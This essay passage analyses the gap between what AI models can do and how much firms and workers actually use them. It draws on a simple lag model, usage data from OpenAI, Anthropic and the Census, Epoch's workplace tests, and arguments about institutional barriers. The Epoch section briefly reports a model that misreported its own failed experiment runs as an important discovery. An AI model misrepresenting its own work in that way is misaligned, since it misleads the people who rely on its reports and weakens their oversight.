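Countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, studied 25 technologies and found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Fink and colleagues get a similar result for technologies invented before 1990, and find that developing countries use a technology on average about 53% as intensively as rich ones. The internet reached a typical country in six years, but developing countries use it less than half as much as rich ones do. An overhang can therefore stay large while adoption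 lags shrink, because whole countries can adopt a technology and still use it only shallowly.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, cite surveys in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, double the share two years before. AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five. They attribute this speed to AI being useful, running on computers people already have, and needing no special training. But they also suspect that some firms will have to reorganise their data and their work before they can use AI for anything complicated. Firms that add a chatbot and change nothing else are a bit like factories that used electric motors to turn their old line shafts.

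### A simple model of the gap

A small model illustrates how a delay of only a few years can produce an overhang that lasts for decades. The model is not a forecast.

Let *C* be the logarithm of capability and *A* the logarithm of the capability that people actually use. Logarithms to base 2 are convenient, because adding 1 then means one doubling. Capability grows at a steady rate *g*, in doublings a year. People close a fixed fraction *k* of the remaining gap each year:

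d*A*/d*t* = *k*(*C* − *A*).

Call the gap *G* = *C* − *A*. Progress widens it by *g* a year and adoption narrows it by *kG*, so

d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *kG*.

The gap stops changing when the two balance, at *G* = *g*/*k*. Use then grows as fast as capability but lags it by an average of 1/*k* years. If *k* is 0.5, people in 2036 use what was possible in 2034.

A common starting point for *g* is the work of METR, a research group that measures AI progress by how long the software tasks that models can complete would take skilled people. In March 2025 METR reported that the task length models could manage with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which makes *g* about 1.7 doublings a year. METR also found signs that the doubling time had been closer to four months from 2024. Seven months is probably too slow for 2026, so the table below gives both.

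| Average lag (1/*k*) | Gap if capability doubles every 7 months | Gap if it doubles every 4 months | Share of the gap left 20 years after progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.4 doublings | 6 doublings | Almost none |
| 5 years | 8.6 doublings | 15 doublings | 2% |
| 10 years | 17 doublings | 30 doublings | 14% |
| 25 years | 43 doublings | 75 doublings | 45% |

At the slower rate of progress, a two-year lag keeps capability about 11 times ahead of use for as long as progress continues, and a ten-year lag eventually puts it about 145,000 times ahead. A gap takes roughly three times the average lag to get within 5% of its final size, so the larger gaps in the table would take decades to build up.

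The last column comes from setting *g* to zero. The gap then shrinks as e^(−*kt*), so with an average lag of ten years, e^(−2), or about 14%, of the logarithmic gap remains after twenty years. A gap of seventeen doublings shrinks to 2.3 doublings, which is still a factor of five. For half of the gap to remain after twenty years without progress, the average lag would have to be about 29 years.

An overhang can last for decades if capability keeps advancing or if *k* is close to zero. Lemon juice was no better in 1795 than in 1601, so only a very low *k* can explain why the navy took so long to adopt it. An AI overhang can last without such a low *k*, as long as the models keep improving. When *k* is near zero, people leave the same useful capability unused for decades, whereas when progress is fast and *k* is moderate, they adopt each new capability within a few years, but by then there are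 newer ones they haven't adopted.

It is hard to tell early on whether a gap comes from a short lag or a long one. If the gap is zero when a technology starts to improve, the model gives a gap after one year of 1.3 doublings for a two-year lag and 1.6 for a ten-year lag. After four years the gaps are 3.0 and 5.7 doublings, but telling them apart would still require a good measure of use.

We can estimate *k* only roughly from history. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. A *k* of 0.04 would mean a 25-year lag. But this is the speed at which countries catch up with each other, and even the leading country may be far behind what the technology can do.

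AI might also raise *k*. In a similar model that Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published in 1966, *k* depends on education, because educated people are better at working out how to use new things. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could do some of this work. If *k* rose suddenly, a large gap would close quickly.

### Where the model breaks down

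A model's capability varies by field. It may be able to do far more in programming than people use it for, yet be barely useful in plumbing, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either.

Task length doesn't measure economic value either. A model that can do tasks 11 times as long is not worth 11 times as much to an accountant whose tasks all take an hour. The larger gaps in the table also can't be taken literally, since thirty doublings would turn a half-hour task into one that would take a person more than 60,000 years of nonstop work. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If progress is steady, a longer lag means a bigger gap, and the gap does not close by itself.

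The equation is probably too optimistic in letting adoption speed up without limit as the gap grows. Real organisations can retrain only so many staff and rewrite only so many procedures in a year. Suppose they can absorb at most one doubling a year while capability gains 1.7. The gap then grows by about 0.7 doublings a year instead of settling, and reaches 14 doublings after twenty years. If progress stopped at that point, catching up would take at least another 14 years.

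A single *k* also hides differences between trades. Suppose programmers have an average lag of two years and hospitals have one of 25 years. Twenty years after progress stopped, the programmers would have closed their gap completely, while the hospitals would still have 45% of theirs. Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so estimates of *k* from early data will mostly reflect them.

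## How much of what AI can do is being used

Economists don't have good measures of what AI models can do or of what people get out of them, so they can't tell how quickly people are closing the gap between the two. The most detailed figures on use come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see what their customers do with AI but also want them to use it more. Government surveys are more neutral, but they mostly record only whether firms use AI at all.

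### Power users and typical users

OpenAI bases its estimate of the overhang on how much reasoning its models do for different users. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the developer can count these in tokens, which are short chunks of text. In January 2026 OpenAI compared the median subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, with the subscriber at the 95th percentile, whom it calls a power user. The power user uses seven times as much reasoning, partly because they send more messages and partly because each message uses almost three times as much. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much as the typical subscriber, excluding the coding tools that the company's engineers use most.

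Everyone on the Plus plan has the same access, so price can't explain the difference between these subscribers, but the kind of work they do can. A florist who wants captions for photographs has no reason to make the model think as hard as a physicist does. The sevenfold figure measures an overhang only to the extent that typical users have work like the power users' that they don't give to the model. The figure could also be too low, since power users may leave much of the model's capability unused.

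Reasoning tokens are also a weak proxy for value. Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks, in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its model Claude. Conversations about better-paid work tended to use more tokens. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question about a dangerous drug combination may matter a great deal even if it is short and easy to answer.

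OpenAI's comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Across more than 70 countries, Plus subscribers in the leading ones use three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI points out that the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who subscribe there are probably unusually keen. A country where only a few thousand programmers subscribe could rank first even if almost nobody else there used AI.

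### Inside organisations that pay for ChatGPT

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, provide a fuller picture of workplaces in *How Organizations Use AI*. They linked the account records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to workers' job titles, the subjects of their messages (classified by software) and the finances of American public companies. Their worker data cover 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, measured six months after each organisation signed up.

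The median public company that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 workers, compared with 424 for the median non-buyer. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the buyers had also spent more per employee on sales, management and administration, which economists use as a rough measure of organisational know-how. This is consistent with AI needing complements that some firms already had. But the link is weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when technology and research-heavy industries are left out. A firm also counts as a non-buyer even if all its staff use a rival product.

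Large firms were more likely to buy ChatGPT but used it less per employee. Within a firm, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user, while managers and executives sent fewer. So the people with the power to reorganise work around AI seem to be among its lighter users, though the number of messages is a poor measure of how important those messages were.

The amount of text that the models produced for Enterprise customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025 it rose nearly fourfold, so about half the growth came from them. Their use doubled at a rate of about 2.7 times a year, which is in the same range as recent growth in the length of tasks that models can do. These figures don't show whether use is keeping up with capability, because nobody knows how much useful work a million tokens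 represent, and newer models may write longer answers.

The study also suggests that use was still fairly shallow. In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documents or technical text with ChatGPT, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. The overwhelming majority of output came from ordinary ChatGPT and similar tools, not from agents. Chatterji and colleagues leave out companies' own software built on OpenAI's models, so the data exclude some deeper use. They also don't know how many people in each kind of job could have used ChatGPT but did not.

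### How many firms use AI at all

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of them had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The rate jumped to about 18% in November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, but much of that month's apparent growth came from the change in wording.

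On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Bigger firms use AI more. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that use averaged 40.7% over six recent surveys for firms with at least 250 staff and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

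Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are probably quicker than most businesses to buy software. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

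| Measure | Share of firms | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| Census, all employers, early October 2026 | 24.6% | AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Census, firms with 250 or more staff, October 2026 | 40.7% | The same |
| St. Louis Fed, September 2026 | Over 50% | Paying for an AI product or service |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | An executive reports that the firm actively uses AI |

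These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. The headline Census rate counts a plumber with three employees the same as a bank, and most firms are small. A firm can also pay for AI in a month when none of its employees use it.

All of them count shallow use as adoption, so answers about the depth of use are more informative. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the past three years. Similarly, in the Census survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their number of employees.

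In one survey, most firms could use AI, but hardly any noticed a difference. Either they were using good tools badly or the tools weren't good enough, and this kind of survey can't show which. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, but they answered before the much stronger models of late 2026 came out.

### How much freedom people give agents

Software engineers use AI far more than executives do. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programming is therefore the best place to look for capability that even heavy users leave unused.

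Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. METR estimated that the best Claude model of the time had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than people give them.

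The comparison with METR overstates the gap, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers measure different things. METR's five hours are how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. If a model works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in half an hour, so a few users may already be giving it tasks of that size. Most requests are also small, and someone who asks an agent to rename a variable isn't wasting its ability to work for hours. A programmer may also reasonably refuse to hand over a long task that has an even chance of failing, particularly if a failure would take hours to discover.

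Better evidence for the overhang is that the longest turns grew steadily over those months instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. Newer users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had probably stopped checking every step and were stepping in when something went wrong, rather than just getting careless.

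Anthropic's June index gets closer still, because it compares people using the same model. People delegated more to Sonnet, a mid-range model, in Claude Code than in the chat product, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Blog posts illustrate the difference, though that comparison isn't restricted to a single model. To write one, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. The requests were similar, so the product and its users' habits must explain a good part of the difference. But Anthropic does not show that the posts were equally good, and people who write blog posts with a coding agent are an unusual group.

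Practice also seems to help people use more of what AI can do. In the March 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) finds that people who have used Claude for longer attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to succeed at them. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the difference in success remains after allowing for the task, the model and the country. If new users do worse than experienced ones with the same model on the same kind of task, they are leaving some capability unused. But part of the gap may come from disappointed users giving up, which would leave mostly successful ones in the experienced group.

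Giving agents more freedom creates new work for the people in charge of them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck even at Anthropic, where by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did.

The June index also contains probably the most direct attempt to compare use with potential across occupations. It sets three estimates side by side:

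- theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do in principle;
- reported exposure, the share of their own tasks that workers think AI could do today without help;
- observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

Theoretical exposure is generally the highest of the three measures and observed exposure the lowest. The gap looks like an overhang, but its size is doubtful. Observed exposure leaves out all use of ChatGPT and other models. The workers' estimates come from about 9,700 fairly regular Claude users, of whom around 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Theoretical exposure includes many tasks that a model may do badly in a real office.

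### Small teams inside unchanged companies

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who advises companies on AI, thinks the problem lies mostly in organisations. In Mollick (2026), *The Organizational AI Gap*, he describes hearing the same story from executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank. In almost every company that has pushed hard to adopt AI, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. They finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. The rest of the company doesn't know what to do with them, which has led to political infighting rather than a general boom.

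This is second-hand testimony. Mollick does not explain how the executives measured productivity, and people tend to tell him about their most impressive teams. Suppose a company of 10,000 has four such teams of three. If each member now does the work of ten people, the company's total output rises by about 1%, too little to notice in its accounts. If each does the work of a hundred, output rises by about 12%, which should be noticeable.

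Company accounts so far show nothing close to a hundredfold gain. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that the economist Torsten Slok found flat revenue per worker at the large American companies in the S&P 500, apart from seven technology giants. Not all of these companies have pushed hard to adopt AI, but the finding suggests either that the hundredfold figure is exaggerated or that much of what the teams produce never becomes something customers pay for. Peck also quotes Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, who sees the second problem in software, where he says AI has made it faster to write code but not to decide what to do with it.

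Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 of the company's business customers and supports Mollick's diagnosis. The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, much as electric motors helped most in factories that owners had laid out for them. Customers who got a lot out of Claude were probably more willing to be interviewed, so we can't infer from these interviews how often reorganisations fail.

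Some of Mollick's own examples point to limits in the models instead. Researchers at Google gave more than 20 real teams an AI colleague for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but when somebody casually asked how a poster was coming along, it shared the unfinished draft, which the poster's owner had not wanted anyone to see. It also bothered senior people with minor problems. Mollick thinks current models are good at helping one person and poor at understanding groups. If so, part of the gap in how organisations use AI is due to an ability the models lack.

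### The case that the models aren't good enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the most general version of this argument in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He thinks big companies fail to transform themselves with AI because it is hard to get ordinary human work out of a language model, not because their managers are too set in their ways.

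Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models were passable at these tasks but never improved. Employees become valuable largely by learning on the job, as they find out what their boss likes, notice their own mistakes and pick up small improvements. A model can do something like this within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten several paragraphs to show what he wanted. But the model lost what it had learned when the session ended.

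The usual remedy is to give the model written notes from earlier sessions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, who has also never played. Nobody would learn to play from these instructions, however good they became.

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel dismissed adoption lags as "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. A model that really was like a person on a server, he argued, would spread through companies faster than human recruits do. It could read all of a firm's documents in minutes, share what it learned with every other copy, and spare the employer the risk of a bad hire. Companies hire people all the time despite these drawbacks, so if they don't take on AI workers in the same way, the simplest explanation is that AI workers aren't yet good enough.

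Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks its researchers do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

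Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

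A person would need to find and fix the faults in every one of those results, so checking still takes a lot of work. The models can't yet do much of this checking, because they ranked their own output above better work by people. A model that scores 82% may therefore save much less than 82% of the labour. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has affected the economy less than benchmark scores would lead people to expect.

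The test is small, and few offices do work like Epoch's. It is also biased towards failure, since removing the tasks that models master leaves the ones they fail. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. But Epoch began handing that work over once a model was good enough, with no sign of a long delay, which supports Patel. Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, though, so one would expect less resistance there than almost anywhere else.

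The Remote Labor Index shows similar results for freelance work, including architecture, video, data analysis and web design. It measures how often an AI agent completes a whole project at least as well as the professional who was paid for it. When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, reached 15.8%.

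OpenAI's January 2026 figure of about 70% on GDPval gives a very different impression of how much paid work AI can do. GDPval leans towards documents and other office work, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D models or video. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and judged that their tasks are too neatly defined for even a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession. Estimates of the overhang therefore depend as much on the choice of capability test as on the measure of use.

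### Where the missing-capability argument falls short

Patel's argument is convincing about replacing workers, but it is less relevant to whether people make good use of what models can already do. A calculator can't replace an accountant, but an accountant who did long division by hand would be leaving a capability unexploited. Similarly, a model that drafts a contract well but can't negotiate it still has a capability that people can leave unexploited.

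Model limitations alone also do not easily explain why people get such different results from the same model. If they were the whole problem, experienced users would do no better than new ones, and switching from chat to a coding agent would not change how much people delegate.

The argument about hiring is also incomplete. Companies can hire people easily partly because contracts, professional licences and insurance already exist for them, and because someone can be sacked or sued if things go wrong. Most of this would be missing for an AI model, even one that learned like a person.

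Still, Patel has identified something that the comparison with electric motors misses. A new employee adapts to the firm, but with today's models the firm has to do most of the adapting, by writing down what everyone knows, cutting jobs into pieces that a model can handle and assigning people to check the results. A model that learned on the job would make much of that unnecessary. The two explanations therefore overlap, because a firm needs to reorganise partly to make up for what the model can't do. Better models could then close a gap that looked like an institutional problem. Epoch's results suggest this could happen quickly. If its two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in tests published three weeks apart.

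### How to tell slow institutions from inadequate models

A good way to tell whether the model or the firm's organisation is limiting the savings would be to compare the same model in new and old firms. Suppose two insurers use it to settle the same kind of claim. One is 80 years old, and the other started last year and designed every job around AI. If the model cuts the cost of a claim by 5% at the old firm and by 40% at the new one, the old firm's organisation is limiting the savings. If both save 5%, the limit is probably the model itself or a law that binds both firms.

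So far there are only hints of this in the data. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, but this doesn't show that they benefit more from it. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning (2026), which found that startups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. These startups also employ a larger share of engineers, which makes the comparison less reliable. People tend to start AI companies in fields where AI already works, and failed startups soon drop out of the data. A fairer test would give the same model to many branches of one company and let a randomly chosen half redesign their jobs.

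Another test is whether the same firm uses AI much more when a better model arrives. If it does, the old model was probably the constraint. The evidence is mixed. Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among all customers at once, however long they had been paying for ChatGPT. This suggests a common cause, such as better models, more than each firm slowly learning at its own pace. The longest runs in Claude Code, by contrast, grew smoothly from one model to the next. Perhaps programmers were still learning to use what their models could already do, while other office workers were waiting for models that could do their jobs. But the difference may also come from the measures themselves, since the first counts all the text that ChatGPT produced at work and the second counts only the longest turns of a coding agent.

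A third, cheaper approach would be to collect tasks that workers tried to do with AI and gave up on, and give them to a skilled user with the same model. The tasks that the skilled user completes belong to the overhang, and the rest were beyond the model. OpenAI has published how many Enterprise users had never tried particular tools, and 14% had never used reasoning, but a count of abandoned tasks would be more useful.

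Comparisons between people using the same model make it fairly likely that an overhang exists in programming. For other office work, nobody has yet shown how much of the gap would remain if every firm used today's models well. The data also cover much too short a period to show whether a gap will last. The Census series began in September 2023, but its question changed in November 2025, which leaves about a year of comparable figures on a technology that may take decades to spread.

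## Whether AI could stay underused for decades

Data on AI use are so recent that any forecast of how long the gap will last depends on arguments about what slows or speeds adoption. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public, in which about 80% of each group expected life to have changed little by the end of 2030. Those forecasts cover only about four years, so they don't show whether the gap could last for decades.

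Whether AI stays underused for decades depends largely on who can refuse to use it and what they lose by refusing. A florist who refuses may lose customers to a nearby shop that uses AI, but a licensing board can refuse on behalf of a whole profession, and the board's members lose almost nothing if they take ten years to change their minds.

### Slow sectors and human bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI models but expects society to absorb them slowly. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he added up American government, healthcare, education and nonprofits and got about half the economy. He called the figures guesses, and they overlap, since many hospitals are nonprofits and governments run most schools. Still, these sectors are large, and Cowen doubts they will use AI well. He thought replacing the organisations that fail to use it would take "say, 30 years".

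Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, adds that less productive sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy (cost disease). Suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 provide care, and each produces one unit. AI then makes the goods workers four times as productive but leaves the carers' productivity unchanged. If people want equal amounts of both, 20 workers will make 80 units of goods and 80 workers will provide 80 units of care. Output rises by 60%, and four-fifths of workers are now in the sector that AI did not change. Even if goods needed no workers, output would only double, because all 100 workers would then be providing care.

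Patel objected that AI could supply extra workers to the slow sectors too, so the calculation would no longer hold. Cowen replied that more intelligence makes every other shortage matter more. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve the drugs. He also thinks that the weakest member of a team often limits what the team achieves, and that people will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI.

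Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sees a similar limit in software. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave in July, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *f* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*f*).

If coding takes up a third of the time on a project and becomes ten times faster, engineers finish the project about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make them only 1.5 times as fast.

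The formula treats the rest of the job as fixed, but people have more reason to speed up the rest once it is the only thing holding them back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If clinical trials are the bottleneck for new drugs, researchers should ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

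But bottlenecks can persist even when there is a good reason to remove them. Cowen pointed out to Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the knowledge needed to supply it isn't scarce. He also suggests that anyone who expects fast adoption should sit in on a university Faculty Senate meeting. A professor who delays an AI curriculum for five years keeps the same job and salary, and by then most of the students who missed out have graduated.

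### Horses and engines

Jason Crawford expects the transition to AI to take decades because earlier transitions were slow. Two hundred years after Newcomen's steam engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways increased the number of horses at first, because horses carried goods between the station and the farm. Steam engines never became light enough for most fields, so farmers had to wait for tractors with internal combustion engines.

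Farmers who kept their horses in 1850 did not yet have a usable machine to replace them. Crawford's examples are therefore better evidence that technologies mature slowly than that people neglect mature ones. When he made the argument in 2024, he thought AI had little ability to plan and was unsuited to work where reliability is critical. Models have since become much better at planning, so part of the delay he expected has already passed.

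Crawford also notes that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. Two earlier transitions are too few to establish a trend. Even if the trend is real, a few decades would be fast by historical standards.

### Speed limits where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller theory of slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They argue that better models change the economy only after people have built products with them, adopted the products and reorganised their work. In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that this reorganisation takes decades and had not really started, even in software.

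Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complicated models are harder to check. This caution can be sensible. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

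The need for safety also slows learning. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could add only a few cars to the road at a time.

Narayanan's team measured the accuracy and reliability of AI agents. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably at any of them. The difference matters in the earlier example, where a task costs $100 by hand, the model costs $1 and checking costs $80. If the failures are random, staff have to check everything, and the average cost is $111 per task. If they know in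 advance which 70 of every 100 tasks the model will get right, they can give it only those and skip the checking, and the average falls to about $31.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using such points to play down AI's impact. A more specific objection is that safety becomes a reason to adopt a tool once it outperforms people. Kapoor and colleagues themselves criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. A regulator who approves a dangerous product may face an inquiry, but few people blame a regulator for deaths that a delayed product would have prevented. Regulators can therefore keep slowing adoption after the safety reason for doing so has gone.

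Narayanan expects AI to follow the usual pattern unless something breaks it, such as AI that greatly improves itself.

### Licences and liability

American states forbid people without a licence to practise law, and it is unclear whether an AI tool that gives legal advice breaks these rules. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the rules affect people whom companies sue over debts. More than 70% of them lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York provides a tick-box form for responding, but its options include "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from prosecution. It won at first, but an appeal court threw out the ruling.

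An AI tool could easily explain the form, but any organisation that offers one risks the same trouble. The lawyers who defend these rules lose little from delay and may gain from having less competition. Delay mostly hurts defendants who can't afford a lawyer and have no say in the rules. But licensing restricts sellers more than users. A defendant can ask a general chatbot what "laches" means, and a survey of law firms wouldn't count this as use of AI in law.

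Curl and colleagues also explain how lawyers could use AI widely without legal services becoming cheaper for clients. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and the judge has much more to read. Something similar may have happened when office records became digital. Searching them got easier, but there was far more to search. The average litigation costs of America's largest companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though evidence on the cause is limited. If AI had this effect, law would have no overhang when measured by use, but a large one under OpenAI's original definition, which depends on the value people get.

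Liability can discourage adoption even where no rule forbids it. A doctor who makes a mistake while following normal practice has a better defence than one who makes it by trusting an unfamiliar AI tool. This effect could reverse once most hospitals use a tool, because a patient's lawyer may then ask why one hospital didn't.

### Public opposition

Cowen told Patel that opposition to AI will grow once it visibly changes the world. He expects many people to feel that they prepared their children for a different kind of life, and he does not think fear of extinction will be the main reason for the opposition. He predicts "a massive fight" but not who will win it. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) thinks AI's supporters are in a weak position because most people have not yet gained anything very tangible from AI, and society resists change more than it did in earlier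 eras.

Voters can keep a working technology out of a country for decades, as Italians did with nuclear power. They voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. But Italy buys electricity from France, which kept building reactors, so Italians still use some nuclear power even though they no longer produce it.

AI would be harder to keep out than nuclear power, because a reactor is a large building that needs uranium and a permit. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They are discussing attempts to keep AI away from attackers, but bans on ordinary use would meet the same problem. People in a town that blocks a data centre can still use models that run elsewhere.

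Opposition to AI is more likely to succeed where one public body decides whether to use it. Parents can press a school board to keep AI out of classrooms, but they can't easily stop their neighbours from asking a chatbot about their taxes.

### AI that does the work of adoption

Earlier technologies needed people to install and adapt them. AI could do some of this work itself. If connecting a model to an insurer's old computer systems takes 10,000 hours of skilled labour, a team of agents might do most of it in weeks. As agents improve, they could do this work faster, which would let institutions adopt more of them sooner.

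Citadel Securities, a financial firm, calls this idea a confusion. According to *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the firm argues that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up its own adoption. Suppose the insurer's project needs a year of engineering and then a year of negotiation with regulators, staff and customers. If agents do the engineering in a month, the project takes 13 months instead of 24. Better engineering agents can't shorten it below the 12 months of negotiation.

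AI could also do some of the second year's work. Patel told Cowen that AI would write the best report the American drug regulator had ever seen. Agents could also answer a regulator's questions overnight and train staff individually. But they can't supply consent, which comes quickly when everyone benefits and slowly when somebody expects to lose a job.

Existing systems are an obstacle too. Microsoft quotes Kevin Scott as saying that he can freely use an agent to build a new prototype, but that many of the products people want have to fit tight constraints. Agents that can read millions of lines of old code should reduce this problem, though they may not find out why a claims clerk ignores a procedure.

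The writer Gwern Branwen thinks the speed of adoption depends on whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. An artist may take decades to master new software, but a customer can replace the artist with AI in minutes. Branwen had been looking for artists to draw decorative capital letters for his website, and expected to pay thousands of dollars and wait months for a good set. He dropped the search the night image generators became good enough. He has since made letters for a single Halloween, which would never have been worth commissioning.

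Nobody could refuse on the artists' behalf. Branwen was the only person who had to agree, he could judge the result at a glance, and a bad letter would have harmed no one. Few hospital decisions meet these conditions.

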